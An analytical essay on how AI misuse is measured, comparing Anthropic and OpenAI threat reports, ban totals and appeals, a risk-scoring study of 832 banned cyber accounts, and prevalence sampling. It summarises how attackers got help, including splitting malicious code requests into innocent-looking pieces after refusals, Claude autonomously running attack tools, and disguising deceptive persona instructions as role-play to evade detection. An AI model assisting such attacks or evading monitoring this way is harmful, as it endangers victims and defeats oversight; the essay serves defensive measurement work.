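One case, if accurately reported, is enough to prove that a kind of misuse exists, and a detailed case can show how it works. Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that, to its knowledge, no private company had previously published evidence that people might be misusing its platform to develop biological weapons. Its five biological cases therefore added to public knowledge, but they can't show how often such misuse occurs.

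A set of cases also gives a lower bound on the number of incidents. Six published cases of weapons work mean there were at least six. But the bound is reliable only if the cases are classified correctly. Anthropic doesn't claim that the researchers in its five biological cases intended harm, so those cases establish at least five breaches of its regional rules, but may not include any misuse attempts.

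Published cases are a poor guide to trends, partly because developers learn from one another. In October 2025, Nimmo and colleagues wrote that OpenAI was increasingly finding people who used several companies' models. Their example was an influence operation exposed by Anthropic, which OpenAI could link to one of its own earlier cases because Anthropic had published the details. People may well have been using more models, but OpenAI would also have found more such links if the companies had simply begun sharing more information.

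Readers also can't tell from published cases how many attempts fail. Someone who gives up after one refusal is unlikely to become a case study, and if a project collapses after a ban, the developer doesn't see it. Comparisons between developers are equally unreliable. Anthropic's case list includes six weapons projects, while OpenAI's seven case studies from October 2025 include none. But the companies may have had different users, looked for different things or chosen different cases to publish.

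### Do attackers gain new abilities?

Developers still draw general conclusions from their cases, and OpenAI's conclusions appear to conflict with Anthropic's. On 7 October 2025, Nimmo and colleagues at OpenAI wrote that people "bolt AI onto old playbooks to move faster" and do not gain new offensive capabilities from the company's models. In September 2026, Anthropic wrote that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers".

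OpenAI based its conclusion about hacking on three cases, which involved a Russian-speaking malware developer, a group of Korean-language accounts, and a group of Chinese-language accounts that wrote deceptive emails and hacking tools. Nimmo and colleagues report that the models refused openly malicious requests, so the users mostly asked for pieces of code that could also have innocent uses. The Chinese-language group mainly gained efficiency. OpenAI lists fewer language errors and quicker fixes among the advantages the group sought.

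The difference in dates explains at most part of the gap. Models improved between October 2025 and September 2026, and Anthropic says that the campaigns it describes would have required many skilled people a year earlier. But Anthropic had detected GTG-1002 about three weeks before OpenAI published its conclusion, so the two companies were already seeing very different things at the same time.

One reason is that people were using the models differently. In OpenAI's malware case, the users got code from ChatGPT and probably assembled it elsewhere. OpenAI states that its models did not run any of the users' tools. In the GTG-1002 case, Claude ran tools against the victims' systems. The reports do not show whether OpenAI had no users like GTG-1002, failed to detect them or left them out.

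OpenAI and Anthropic also use different tests of how much AI helped an attacker. OpenAI asks whether its models provided anything that attackers could not have found in public sources. Anthropic assesses "uplift", meaning how much more harm someone can do with AI than without it, and considers speed, scale and depth. Under Anthropic's test, an attacker who uses AI to do a month's work in a day with well-known methods has gained a great deal, even though OpenAI's test would show no gain.

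The two companies largely agree about attackers' methods. Anthropic writes that "the attacks themselves are familiar" and that no operation in its report depended on an entirely new technique. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) summarised the report's hacking chapter under the heading "Cheaper attacks, not new ones", which would also be a fair summary of OpenAI's position.

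Anthropic's claim about skill is harder to support. It requires a case in which an unskilled attacker succeeded, but most of the attackers in Anthropic's best-documented cases were probably skilled. Anthropic describes GTG-1002 as well resourced and professionally coordinated, and links GTG-20006 to state espionage. In another case, a group in China targeted about 50 organisations. Two of its members were undergraduates, but both were studying computing, and one had interned at a security company and was applying for a job in offensive hacking.

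The case of the French-speaking hacktivist (a politically motivated hacker) who attacked European political parties with stolen keys provides better support. The hacktivist worked alone and gained internal access to at least 14 of 42 targets. But they built custom tools with Claude's help and exploited a previously undocumented flaw in the website software WordPress, and Anthropic doesn't report what they could do without AI. The case is good evidence that one person can now do the work of several, but weaker evidence that this takes no expertise.

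Anthropic's claim may look stronger than it is because the company selects which cases to publish. If most unskilled attackers failed even with Claude's help, few of their failures would be novel enough to publish. OpenAI's claim rests on a lack of evidence in three cases, which cannot rule out new capabilities in others. OpenAI's reports from June and July 2026 don't settle the question because they deal with propaganda and scams.

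### What outsiders can check

Security researchers criticised Anthropic's report on GTG-1002 soon after it appeared, mainly for omitting indicators of compromise. These are traces of an attack, such as network addresses or malicious files, that other organisations can look for in their own systems. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, said the report contained nothing defenders could act on and that existing defences already covered the methods it described. According to BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025), some critics called the report "made up".

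Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) reported that others doubted how independently Claude had worked. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but wanted more detail. She pointed out that readers did not know how often people had intervened, or which tasks AI had sped up compared with standard tools.

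Klein replied in CyberScoop that Anthropic had shared indicators with technology firms, research labs and other organisations that had agreements with it, but did not want to release them publicly. This answers part of Beaumont's criticism, because those partners could use the indicators to defend themselves. Outsiders still could not use them to check the report, although keeping indicators private is not evidence that Anthropic invented the attack.

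The attribution to China was also difficult to verify. Klein cited the choice of targets, similarities to earlier Chinese operations, and the group's working hours, which resembled an office schedule with a break on a Chinese holiday. He said he could not disclose all the evidence. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would use an American company's model when they could build their own. She suggested that they might have wanted Anthropic to notice them, but offered no direct evidence.

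Anthropic's September 2026 report gives more technical evidence. It lists indicators for several operations, including GTG-20006 and the dating-app network. For the dating apps, these are web domains, a network address, a server and software package names. Anthropic shared other details only with Apple and Google, whose app stores the operators had deceived.

| Case | What prompted the investigation | What outsiders can check |
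|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | Detection of sustained activity | No published indicators |
| GTG-20006 | Not stated | Indicators, names of malware and a Microsoft report on one of the methods |
| Yemen | Internal search for weapons work | No published indicators |
| Avian influenza | Not stated | Little, because Anthropic withholds names and places |
| Orthopoxvirus | Not stated | Little, for the same reason |
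| Cambodian scams | Lead from WhatsApp | Some of the images the network made |

Indicators can confirm that an operation existed, but not what the AI did in it. A company that finds a published address in its network records has evidence of contact with the attackers, but it can't see their conversations with Claude, so it can't check how much of the work the model did. Easterly's question about human intervention would remain open even if Anthropic had published every indicator it had for GTG-1002.

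Independent reports have a similar limit. In the Chinese-language case, Nimmo and colleagues found that someone had registered a ChatGPT account with an email address that had reportedly sent phishing messages. This is good evidence that the account belonged to the attackers. The Korean-language accounts overlapped with a campaign that the security company Trellix had described, but OpenAI found no evidence that its models had produced the malware used in that campaign.

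### Commercial and political motives

Anthropic says it publishes its cases because it has a responsibility to disclose misuse, and it hopes other developers and governments will learn from them. Case reports can also help sell a product. Near the end of its report on GTG-1002, Anthropic argues that the abilities that make Claude useful to attackers also make it crucial for defence, and says its own investigators used Claude extensively. One security consultant, quoted in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*, called the report "90% Flex 10% Value".

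Some reports concern the developer's rivals or critics. Anthropic accuses competing companies of distillation. One campaign in OpenAI's June 2026 report spread the claim that AI data centres were raising household electricity bills in the United States. OpenAI needs such data centres for its business. It linked the other campaign to accounts that falsely claimed ChatGPT users' data had been stolen. In the same report, OpenAI describes its mission as building "democratic AI" and calls AI infrastructure a foundation of American technological leadership.

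The reports also include much that reflects badly on their publishers. Anthropic disclosed that Claude helped a weapons programme in Yemen and wrote a virus research proposal in an hour. It also reported that Claude had invented findings, which weakened its own most striking claim about GTG-1002. A company concerned only with its image could have left these details out or published nothing.

OpenAI was similarly restrained about the effects of the June campaigns. It placed them in the lowest of six categories on the Breakout Scale, which measures how far an influence operation spreads, and found that most posts received little or no response. OpenAI also called the American debate over AI and technology policy legitimate, and acknowledged that the public was already concerned about energy prices.

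Commercial and political interests are more likely to influence which cases a company publishes and what lessons it draws from them than to lead it to invent cases. Nothing above suggests that either company invented any. OpenAI devoted a full report to two campaigns that had reached almost nobody, saying they mattered because of what they revealed about the intentions of Chinese influence operators. It might have given less attention to a campaign of the same size on a subject that concerned it less.

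## Totals and analyses of banned accounts

A total of banned accounts includes every ban, not only the notable ones that appear in case reports. But it shows almost nothing about what the banned users were trying to do. Anthropic publishes a total for each half-year, and in June 2026 it also published a study of 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse.

### What Anthropic's totals include

Anthropic (2026) reports on its Transparency Hub, a web page of enforcement figures, that it banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026. Banned users filed 398,000 appeals in those six months, and Anthropic overturned 42,000 bans. The series goes back to the second half of 2024, for which Anthropic (2025) reported 1.1 million bans. The total fell to 690,000 in the first half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2025, published that August) and rose to 1.45 million in the second half (Anthropic, 2026,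 published in January). The last two columns of the table are calculated by simple division.

| Half-year | Banned accounts | Appeals | Bans overturned | Appeals per 100 bans | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3 | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1 | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6 | 3.3% |
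| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5 | 10.6% |

Anthropic's latest total of banned accounts is almost eight times the previous one, and the company gives no breakdown by reason. The two 2025 editions of the page described bans as enforcement of its Usage Policy, the rules on what people may do with Claude. The 2026 editions add its terms of service and its Supported Region Policy, which limits Claude to certain countries. The total therefore counts someone banned only for using Claude in an unsupported country the same as someone banned for seeking help with a weapon.

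Anthropic may have counted regional bans all along and only mentioned them later. If it instead added them to the count at that point, the last two totals cover more kinds of ban than the first two, and part of the rise comes from the change in definition.

The total presumably excludes milder penalties. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* lists warnings, slower access, usage limits and suspensions alongside termination. It also notes that a blocked answer does not by itself indicate a violation.

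Some banned accounts may never have sent Claude a request. IT之家's *报告称 Claude 半年封杀 1140 万个账号，申诉后仅 4.2 万翻案* (2026), a Chinese article about the 11.4 million bans, mentions complaints from people who say they lost their accounts within 15 minutes of signing up, before they had typed anything. Nobody has verified these complaints, but they are plausible, because a developer can often recognise accounts created in bulk from the way they register. Such bans may prevent spam or fraud, but they involve no attempt to misuse the model.

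Fraudulent accounts can also come in very large groups. PC Gamer's *Anthropic is loudly complaining about other companies using Claude* reports that Anthropic traced more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to three companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, which it accused of distillation. A few operators like these can noticeably change a half-year total. The total fell by more than a third between late 2024 and early 2025, while Claude was gaining users. A large wave of automated sign-ups in the earlier period would be enough to explain the drop, and seems more likely than an equally large fall in misuse.

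### The missing denominator

The page doesn't give the total number of accounts, but revenue can serve as a rough substitute when adjusting the bans for growth. According to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026), Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier. Revenue grew 14-fold while bans grew between 16- and 17-fold. Anthropic banned about 595 accounts per million dollars of revenue in early 2025 and about 700 in early 2026.

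On this measure, nearly all of the increase in bans comes from the growth of the business. But revenue probably grew much faster than the number of users. Customers who were already paying a year earlier were spending roughly nine times as much by September 2026, and many banned accounts presumably never paid anything. If the number of accounts grew only fourfold, for example, bans per account also rose about fourfold. Nobody outside Anthropic can tell which estimate is closer to the truth.

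Anthropic's filing for a stock market listing also measures rule-breaking, as a share of its revenue. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that 5% to 7% of its revenue between January and September 2026 came from customers who were breaking its rules. The estimate covers revenue from these customers before Anthropic limited or ended their access.

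"Misuse" is a misleading word for most of what this estimate may include. A second article, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026), says the estimate covers breaches of usage policies or commercial terms. An article in the Russian trade publication Sostav, *Anthropic могла заработать до $2,3 млрд на нарушителях правил доступа к Claude* (2026), includes among the violations unauthorised resale and use in countries such as Russia, where Anthropic does not offer Claude. People who bought access from a reseller may have used it for ordinary work.

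A share of revenue also gives the most weight to the customers who spend the most, such as large resellers, and none to free users, even one who asked for help with a weapon. So although the figure is a true percentage, it cannot serve as the base rate of misuse.

The estimate depends on detection as well. In August and September 2026, Anthropic expanded its systems for detecting violations, and it warned in the filing that the figure may change as monitoring finds activity it had missed. Sostav reports that owners of Russian accounts then faced mass blocking in October. New restrictions on the use of Claude take effect on 12 November, according to IT之家. The ban total for the second half of 2026 will reflect all of this, so it could rise sharply even if misuse attempts do not increase.

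### Counts from OpenAI

OpenAI's threat reports contain no total comparable to Anthropic's. Their best-known figure is the more than 40 networks that OpenAI had disrupted and reported by October 2025. Nimmo and colleagues count four kinds of activity: authoritarian governments' efforts to control their populations or coerce other states, scams, hacking and covert influence. A network could have a handful of accounts or many thousands, so the count is a poor measure of scale.

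OpenAI's June 2026 report described two more Chinese clusters but did not update the total. CoinGape's *OpenAI Bans Russia and Iran-Linked Accounts Over Secret Influence Operations* mentions 30 influence operations that OpenAI had studied since early 2024. These operations cover an extra year, and CoinGape, a cryptocurrency news site, gives the number second-hand, so subtracting it from the 40 networks would not show how many were scam and hacking groups.

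Reports of child sexual abuse material allow a more direct comparison, because both companies send them to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. In the first half of 2026 OpenAI sent 126,597 reports and Anthropic sent 15,079. OpenAI sent more than eight times as many, but it also has far more users, and its customers may upload more images. The number of reports also increases when a company searches more thoroughly.

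Anthropic's figures depend heavily on how it searches. In the first half of 2025, when it reported 613 pieces of content, it described only hash matching, which compares an uploaded file with a list of known images. It then began to mention classifiers, and the number rose to 5,005 in the second half of the year. Of the 15,079 reports in early 2026, 12,614 came from hash matching and 2,018 from a classifier that looks for images missing from the list. Hash matching alone would have missed those 2,018, even though users would have uploaded the same images. Anthropic also switched from counting pieces of content to counting reports, which makes the size of the increase less clear than its direction.

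People sometimes make mistakes when compiling these figures. No AI Lockout's *Public Data. Public Sources*, a campaign page about account bans, warns that disclosures from different platforms are not always comparable, but it describes Anthropic's half-yearly figures as quarterly, which would double the apparent rate of bans. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) can also cause confusion because it covers only the Claude.ai features that fall under the European law.

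### How bans relate to the amount of misuse

Even a total that left out spam and regional bans would not measure misuse. The earlier formula for detections also works for bans, with one more term for the cases that reviewers confirm and act on:

bans = misuse attempts × coverage × sensitivity × share confirmed and acted on

The formula assumes that each attempt comes from a separate account and that reviewers ban no one wrongly. Suppose people make 10,000 misuse attempts in a period. The developer can inspect 80% of them, its detectors catch 25% of those, and reviewers confirm and act on 90% of what the detectors catch. The developer therefore bans 10,000 × 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.9 = 1,800 accounts. The table compares this with three other periods.

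| | Attempts | Coverage | Sensitivity | Confirmed and acted on | Bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10,000 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.9 | 1,800 |
| Better detectors | 10,000 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 3,600 |
| Twice the misuse, half the coverage | 20,000 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.9 | 1,800 |
| Twice the misuse, half the sensitivity | 20,000 | 0.8 | 0.125 | 0.9 | 1,800 |

If a developer improves its detectors, its bans could double even though people attempt no more misuse than before. A newspaper could wrongly report the increase as a surge in AI crime.

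The opposite mistake, assuming that misuse is steady because bans are, is more dangerous. Misuse doubles in both of the last two rows, but the developer still reports 1,800 bans. Coverage might halve because many customers move to services where the developer keeps no records, and sensitivity might halve because people get better at making harmful work look ordinary. In either case, the number of attempts that escape a ban rises from 8,200 to 18,200, and the ban total doesn't show the increase.

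Rough values for the last three terms give only a very imprecise estimate of the number of attempts. If coverage lies between 0.6 and 0.9, sensitivity between 0.1 and 0.6, and the confirmed share between 0.8 and 1, the same 1,800 bans could result from anywhere between about 3,300 and 37,500 attempts. Most of that uncertainty comes from sensitivity, which developers can test but rarely publish.

Dangerous requests are also likely to go unnoticed in a large total. Anthropic rounds its latest figure to the nearest 100,000. If bans for seeking help with biological weapons had doubled from 1,800 to 3,600 (invented numbers), the published total would still have been 11.4 million.

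### Appeals and wrongful bans

Successful appeals are the only published evidence of how often Anthropic bans people by mistake. The 42,000 bans it overturned in the first half of 2026 equal 0.37% of all bans in that period. This is roughly the minimum share of bans that were mistaken, assuming Anthropic overturns bans because they were wrong and not out of leniency. The figure is approximate because some of the appeals may concern bans from the previous half-year.

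The maximum number of mistaken bans is much harder to find, because there were only 3.5 appeals for every 100 bans. If unappealed bans were wrong as often as appealed ones, Anthropic would have banned about 1.2 million accounts by mistake. That figure is probably too high. Someone who runs thousands of spam accounts has little reason to appeal each ban, so innocent people are likely to be more common among those who appeal. But some innocent people don't appeal either, especially if they had a free account and can easily switch to another service.

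IT之家 points out that nine in ten appeals fail and accuses Anthropic of preferring to ban ten thousand people wrongly rather than let one offender go. The failure rate cannot support the accusation, because most appeals would also fail if most of the bans were correct.

An appeal success rate of 10.6% could mean that 10.6% of the people who appeal are innocent and the reviewers recognise all of them, or that half are innocent and the reviewers recognise only about one in five. In the second case, Anthropic would have rejected more than 150,000 justified appeals. Anthropic reviews its own decisions, so a rejected appeal shows only that the company looked at the case again, or says it did, and reached the same view.

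Complaints in the article give some reason to worry about the quality of the reviews. One developer with a paid plan lost access on 3 October 2026, was told only that the account had broken the usage policy, and had further requests closed automatically. Another user appealed three times without learning a specific reason. Complaints like these come from the angriest users, so they can't show how common the problem is. They do suggest that some users appeal the same ban several times. If so, the share of users who succeed differs from the share of appeals that succeed.

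The success rate of appeals roughly tripled between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. Anthropic may have banned more people by mistake as it expanded enforcement, but more careful reviewers or a different mix of appellants would also have raised the rate. Distinguishing these explanations would require reviewing a random sample of bans, including those nobody appealed.

### The study of 832 banned accounts

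An analysis of what banned users did can provide information that a total can't. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examines 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and human investigators had identified the accounts. The paper excludes other banned accounts because there was too little detail about what their users had done.

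Anthropic summarized the activity it had seen from each account. The authors then matched the methods described in the summaries to MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of cyberattack methods. The catalogue divides an attack into tactics, which are goals such as getting into a network or avoiding detection, and lists techniques for achieving each one. They recorded 13,873 observations of 482 techniques, covering all 14 tactics.

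Most of the 832 accounts used AI to prepare for attacks, with 560 (67.3%) using it to develop malware and 64.7% using it to disguise files or code. Only 54 accounts (6.5%) used it for lateral movement, which is moving from one computer to others inside a network the attacker has already entered. The other 778 may also have moved through networks, but with ordinary hacking tools that Anthropic could not observe.

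As with case reports, the analysis needs detail, so accounts with long records are more likely to be included, and this probably affects the percentages. Developing malware with Claude produces a lot of code and corrections, so it may well be more common among the 832 accounts than among all those that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse. The finding that 80% of the accounts had misused Claude Code may well be inflated for the same reason, since a programming tool tends to leave detailed records.

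Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) reports that 67.3% of the accounts in the study, or 560 accounts over a year, had written malware. It also says that the study covered only a subset of the accounts Anthropic had banned, which is easy to leave out when repeating the result. Applying the percentage to all banned accounts would greatly overstate the number of malware developers. Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025 alone, and two thirds of those would be nearly a million.

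### How the risk score works

Guru and colleagues also gave each account an AI Risk Enablement Score (ARiES) from 0 to 100. The score combines the user's threat profile, how much the model contributed to the harm the user requested, and the observed or potential impact. The researchers then sorted the accounts into low, medium, high and critical risk.

Traditional formulas for cyber risk multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, so the result is zero if any of them is zero. That makes sense for predicting whether an attack will succeed, because an attack usually fails if it lacks something essential. ARiES adds its components instead. If each component counted for a third of the score, an account with 0 for its threat profile and 90 out of 100 for each of the other two would score 60, while multiplying them would give zero.

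The paper is concerned with cases that a multiplied score would miss. An inexperienced user experimenting with a coding tool might accidentally produce software that can break into computers and spread by itself. The user meant no harm, but a developer would still want to know that the model had produced it. Another user might build working malware on purpose but not yet have attacked anyone.

Adding the components is a reasonable way to decide which accounts deserve attention, but Guru and colleagues warn that the resulting scores do not predict whether an attack will succeed. Depending on the weights, an account can reach medium risk entirely or almost entirely because of its potential impact, so a higher average score does not necessarily mean that attackers caused more damage.

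The score includes a judgement of each user's technical skill, but the ranking doesn't depend heavily on it. In a test that removed this element, the six highest-scoring accounts stayed in the same order, and the ranking of all 832 barely changed (the rank correlation was 0.96, where 1 would mean no change). Skill was only weakly related to the rest of the score, with a correlation of 0.28. These checks don't show that high-scoring accounts did more harm, which would require information about victims.

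Lateral movement was the strongest marker of a high score. The 54 accounts that used AI for it averaged 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole set. Part of this difference may come from the scoring itself, which the authors say gives lateral movement one of the highest risk weights.

The number of techniques an account used was a much poorer guide to its risk. GTG-1002, the Chinese espionage group, received the maximum score of 100 but used only 30 techniques, fewer than several low-risk accounts. Guru and colleagues attribute the group's score to how it linked the techniques, with Claude carrying out one stage of an attack after another. The catalogue has no entry for that kind of automation, so the 13,873 observations don't capture what the researchers consider most dangerous.

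### Did the attackers become more dangerous?

The share of the study's accounts at medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the second. Most of the change was from low to medium risk. Guru and colleagues say that more than half of the accounts were at medium risk in the second period, so at most about 6% can have been at high or critical risk.

Chance is unlikely to explain the difference of more than 22 percentage points between the two periods. If the 832 accounts were split evenly between the periods, the margin of error on the difference would be about 7 points. But this calculation covers only random variation, not changes in which accounts Anthropic found and chose to study.

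To see how large such a change would have to be, it helps to use odds, which here means the number of higher-risk accounts (medium or above) for each low-risk one. The odds were 0.335 ÷ 0.665 = 0.504 in the first period and 0.561 ÷ 0.439 = 1.278 in the second. They follow a simple rule:

odds in the study = odds among all attackers × (chance of including a higher-risk account ÷ chance of including a low-risk account)

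Anthropic "includes" an account if it detects the account, bans it and has enough detail to select it. If the attackers did not change, the ratio in brackets must have risen by a factor of about 2.5 (1.278 ÷ 0.504).

Suppose there are 1,000 low-risk and 500 higher-risk accounts in both periods. In the first period, Anthropic detects and selects 20% of each group, which gives 200 low-risk and 100 higher-risk accounts, so 33% are higher-risk. In the second, it is better at finding higher-risk accounts and includes 50% of them, but still only 20% of the low-risk ones. The study now has 200 low-risk and 250 higher-risk accounts, so the higher-risk share rises to 56% even though attackers' behavior hasn't changed.

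A 2.5-fold change in the ratio in one year is large but possible, especially as Anthropic was learning from cases such as GTG-1002 during the study. A smaller change would explain part of the rise. If the ratio rose from 1 to 1.5, the true share of higher-risk accounts would have risen from 33.5% to about 46%, still a serious increase but only a little over half as large as the published one.

The scoring could also have raised the figures. ARiES adds up evidence from Anthropic's safety classifiers and from intelligence about attackers, so the same behaviour could have scored higher in the second period if Anthropic had gathered better evidence. The median account used 16 techniques in both periods, which is some evidence against this explanation, because more detailed records would probably also have revealed more techniques.

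Guru and colleagues concede that "improved threat detection techniques may have contributed to this increase". They do not think better detection is the whole cause, because they also saw more users asking for help inside networks they had already entered. Use of AI for account discovery, finding out what user accounts exist on a system, rose by 8.9% between the two periods, and use for automated data theft rose by 6.2%. Use for developing tools and other capabilities fell by 12%, and use for phishing fell by 8.6%.

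These shifts are as consistent with better detection as with the study's explanation. If Anthropic got better at finding people who were attacking live networks, account discovery and data theft would become more common in the study, and phishing would become less common even if attackers were doing as much of it as before. The techniques and the risk scores come from the same selected accounts, so they can't confirm each other. Comparing accounts caught by one unchanged detector in both periods would be more informative, because improvements elsewhere in the system could not affect the comparison.

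### Is the number of attackers growing?

The first key finding is that "the number of actors using AI for cyber operations is growing", based on the rise in the higher-risk share from 33% to 56%. But a percentage of a selected group can't show that the number of actors grew. If 2,000 attackers used Claude in the first six months and only 1,000 in the second, a rise in the higher-risk share from 33.5% to 56.1% would mean that the number of higher-risk attackers fell from 670 to 561 and the number of low-risk attackers fell by two thirds.

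Counting every account that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse in each period would be a better start, but the count would still depend on the coverage and sensitivity of detection and on the number of accounts per attacker. The study treats each account as one "actor", although one person can run several accounts.

The claim may still be true. Anthropic's revenue grew 14-fold between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, and attackers probably increased their use of Claude along with everyone else. But the number of attackers could be growing only because the total number of users is, and attackers' share of users could be unchanged or even smaller.

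Guru and colleagues report that Anthropic has already used their results to update its classifiers to detect the highest-risk users. This update alone will probably mean that the next group of banned accounts contains more of those users, so repeating the study would not settle the matter unless Anthropic accounted for the change.

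## Estimating how common misuse is from samples of traffic

A developer can estimate the base rate of misuse by checking a random sample of conversations instead of counting bans. If reviewers find misuse in 20 of 10,000 conversations sampled from a month of traffic, the best estimate for the whole month is 0.2%. The margin of error from sampling alone is about 0.09 percentage points in either direction.

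The developer first has to define the population, for example all conversations in its consumer app in June, because the estimate applies only to that population. Every conversation in it needs a known chance of being selected. Reviewers need a written rule for what counts as misuse, and the developer has to estimate the error from both random sampling and wrong labels.

The rule must also specify whether reviewers examine single conversations or whole accounts, because some misuse is not visible in a single conversation. In the dating-app case, Claude's personas sent roughly 2.36 million messages in two weeks. Anthropic says that the operator's instructions read like ordinary role-play and that the deception was not visible in any single exchange. Reviewers could read hundreds of these conversations in a random sample and reasonably label them all innocent. Sampling whole accounts would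 reveal more, but reviewers would have to read much more private material.

In a targeted search, by contrast, investigators look where they expect to find misuse. This is a far better way to catch people than random sampling, because almost all conversations in a random sample involve no misuse. But the share of misuse investigators find in a targeted search doesn't show how common misuse is in the rest of the traffic.

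### Anthropic's 30-day sweep

Anthropic describes one such search in the biology chapter of its September 2026 report. The company reviewed 30 days of use that it linked to "adversarial state institutions" and counted about 35 separate research efforts. Most were "ordinary civilian science", but some had notable dual-use potential. Claude's help ranged from organising documents to real research assistance.

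If "most" means more than half, at most 17 of the 35 efforts were not ordinary science. Anthropic doesn't give the exact number or say how many accounts or conversations it searched, so readers can't calculate a rate even for these institutions. The search would have missed researchers who hid their affiliation well, and their work may have been quite different.

Still, Anthropic's sweep counted innocent work as well, which case reports don't do. Most users linked to these institutions were not doing dangerous research.

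At least one news report left out that most of the research efforts were ordinary civilian science. Scripps News, carrying a CNN story, wrote that Anthropic had identified about 35 research efforts "with potentially concerning activity", which makes all 35 look suspect. Anthropic's wording made this mistake easy, because the sentence before the figure is about the range of "potentially concerning activity" on its platform.

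The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* similarly overstated the five detailed case studies. It reported that researchers had used the models "to develop biological weapons", although Anthropic does not claim that any of the researchers intended harm.

### How social media companies measure prevalence

Social media companies have used samples for years to estimate how common violating content is. Meta's *Prevalence metric* explains that the company takes a sample of views on Facebook and Instagram, and its staff label by hand the content that people saw. Meta counts views because one post may reach a million people while another reaches nobody. Its *Measuring Prevalence of Violating Content on Facebook* (2019) compares the method to air-quality stations, which test samples of air to estimate the concentration of pollutants.

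The resulting percentages are small. For example, Meta's *Q3 One Pager* (2022) estimates that bullying and harassment accounted for 8 of every 10,000 views on Facebook and 4 to 5 of every 10,000 on Instagram.

Meta also publishes a "proactive rate", the share of removed content that its own systems found before any user reported it. For hate speech, this rose from 23.6% to more than 97%. But Meta concedes in *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook* (2021) that the rate "doesn't tell us what we are missing", and calls prevalence its most important metric.

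The proactive rate can be misleading because it counts only the posts Meta removes. Suppose users publish 10,000 hateful posts and Meta removes 400, of which its systems found 388 first. The proactive rate is 97%, but 9,600 posts are still online. The real proportions may have been similar. Engadget's *Meta's latest transparency report details bullying on Facebook and Instagram* cites internal documents in which Facebook's researchers estimated that the company acted on only 3% to 5% of hate speech.

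Facebook disputed such claims and pointed to its low prevalence figures, but the claims and the figures could both be correct. Prevalence can be low even when Facebook removes hardly any violating posts, as long as few people see the ones it misses. Engadget notes the criticism that prevalence can hide the true amount of violating content.

YouTube has a similar measure, the Violative View Rate, which Google's *Transparency Report* describes as an estimate of the share of views that go to videos breaking YouTube's rules, excluding spam. Google paid for an outside assessment of the method by Barnett. Analysis Group's *YouTube's Violative View Rate Methodology* (2021) reports that he read company documents, interviewed Google's data scientists and analysed summary data, and found the method "thoroughly sensible". The assessment covered the statistics but not whether reviewers labelled the videos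 correctly.

The method is harder to apply to AI models because chatbot conversations are private, and reviewing a random sample would mostly expose innocent people's conversations. Views are also a poor unit, because the user may be the only person who sees the answer to a dangerous question. A developer would have to count conversations or accounts instead, and either count would give a request for a spam email the same weight as a request for help with a pathogen.

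Automated labelling reduces the privacy problem. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that the image-sharing service Pinterest has run every day for over a year. A language model does most of the labelling, at less than a tenth of the cost of human review. Before Pinterest uses the model's labels for a new policy, it compares them with the majority vote of three human labels. Outsiders can study the method, but Pinterest keeps its prevalence figures for sensitive policies confidential.

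### Estimates from AI developers

Anthropic has been able to analyse large random samples of conversations since 2024. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) describes a system in which a model summarises each conversation, software groups similar summaries, and a model describes each group. Analysts read these descriptions instead of the conversations. A run on 100,000 conversations costs about $49, so cost is hardly an obstacle.

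The researchers applied Clio to a random sample of one million conversations from the free and Pro versions of Claude.ai. They excluded business customers and everyone who used Claude through the API, which lets other software send requests to the model. Web and mobile app development was the largest category, with more than 10% of conversations.

Clio works much less well for rare misuse. To protect privacy, it discards any group with too few accounts or conversations. In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations, it put 94% in the right category. A 6% error rate makes little difference to a category that accounts for a tenth of all use, but in one that accounts for a thousandth, misplaced conversations could easily outnumber the correct ones. Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio is not useful for finding rare behaviour, such as a single case of extreme misuse, and that it cannot prove that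 something is absent.

For safety investigations, Anthropic drops Clio's minimum group sizes and can trace results back to accounts. It used Clio this way to find a network of accounts that asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the individual conversations broke the rules, so a reviewer labelling them one at a time would not have flagged any.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how many users show possible signs of a mental health crisis or of unhealthy attachment to the chatbot. This is the closest an AI developer has come to publishing a figure for how common misuse is. These users are not misusing ChatGPT, but OpenAI would face the same statistical problems in estimating misuse.

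| Possible sign | Share of users active in a week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal thoughts or plans | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

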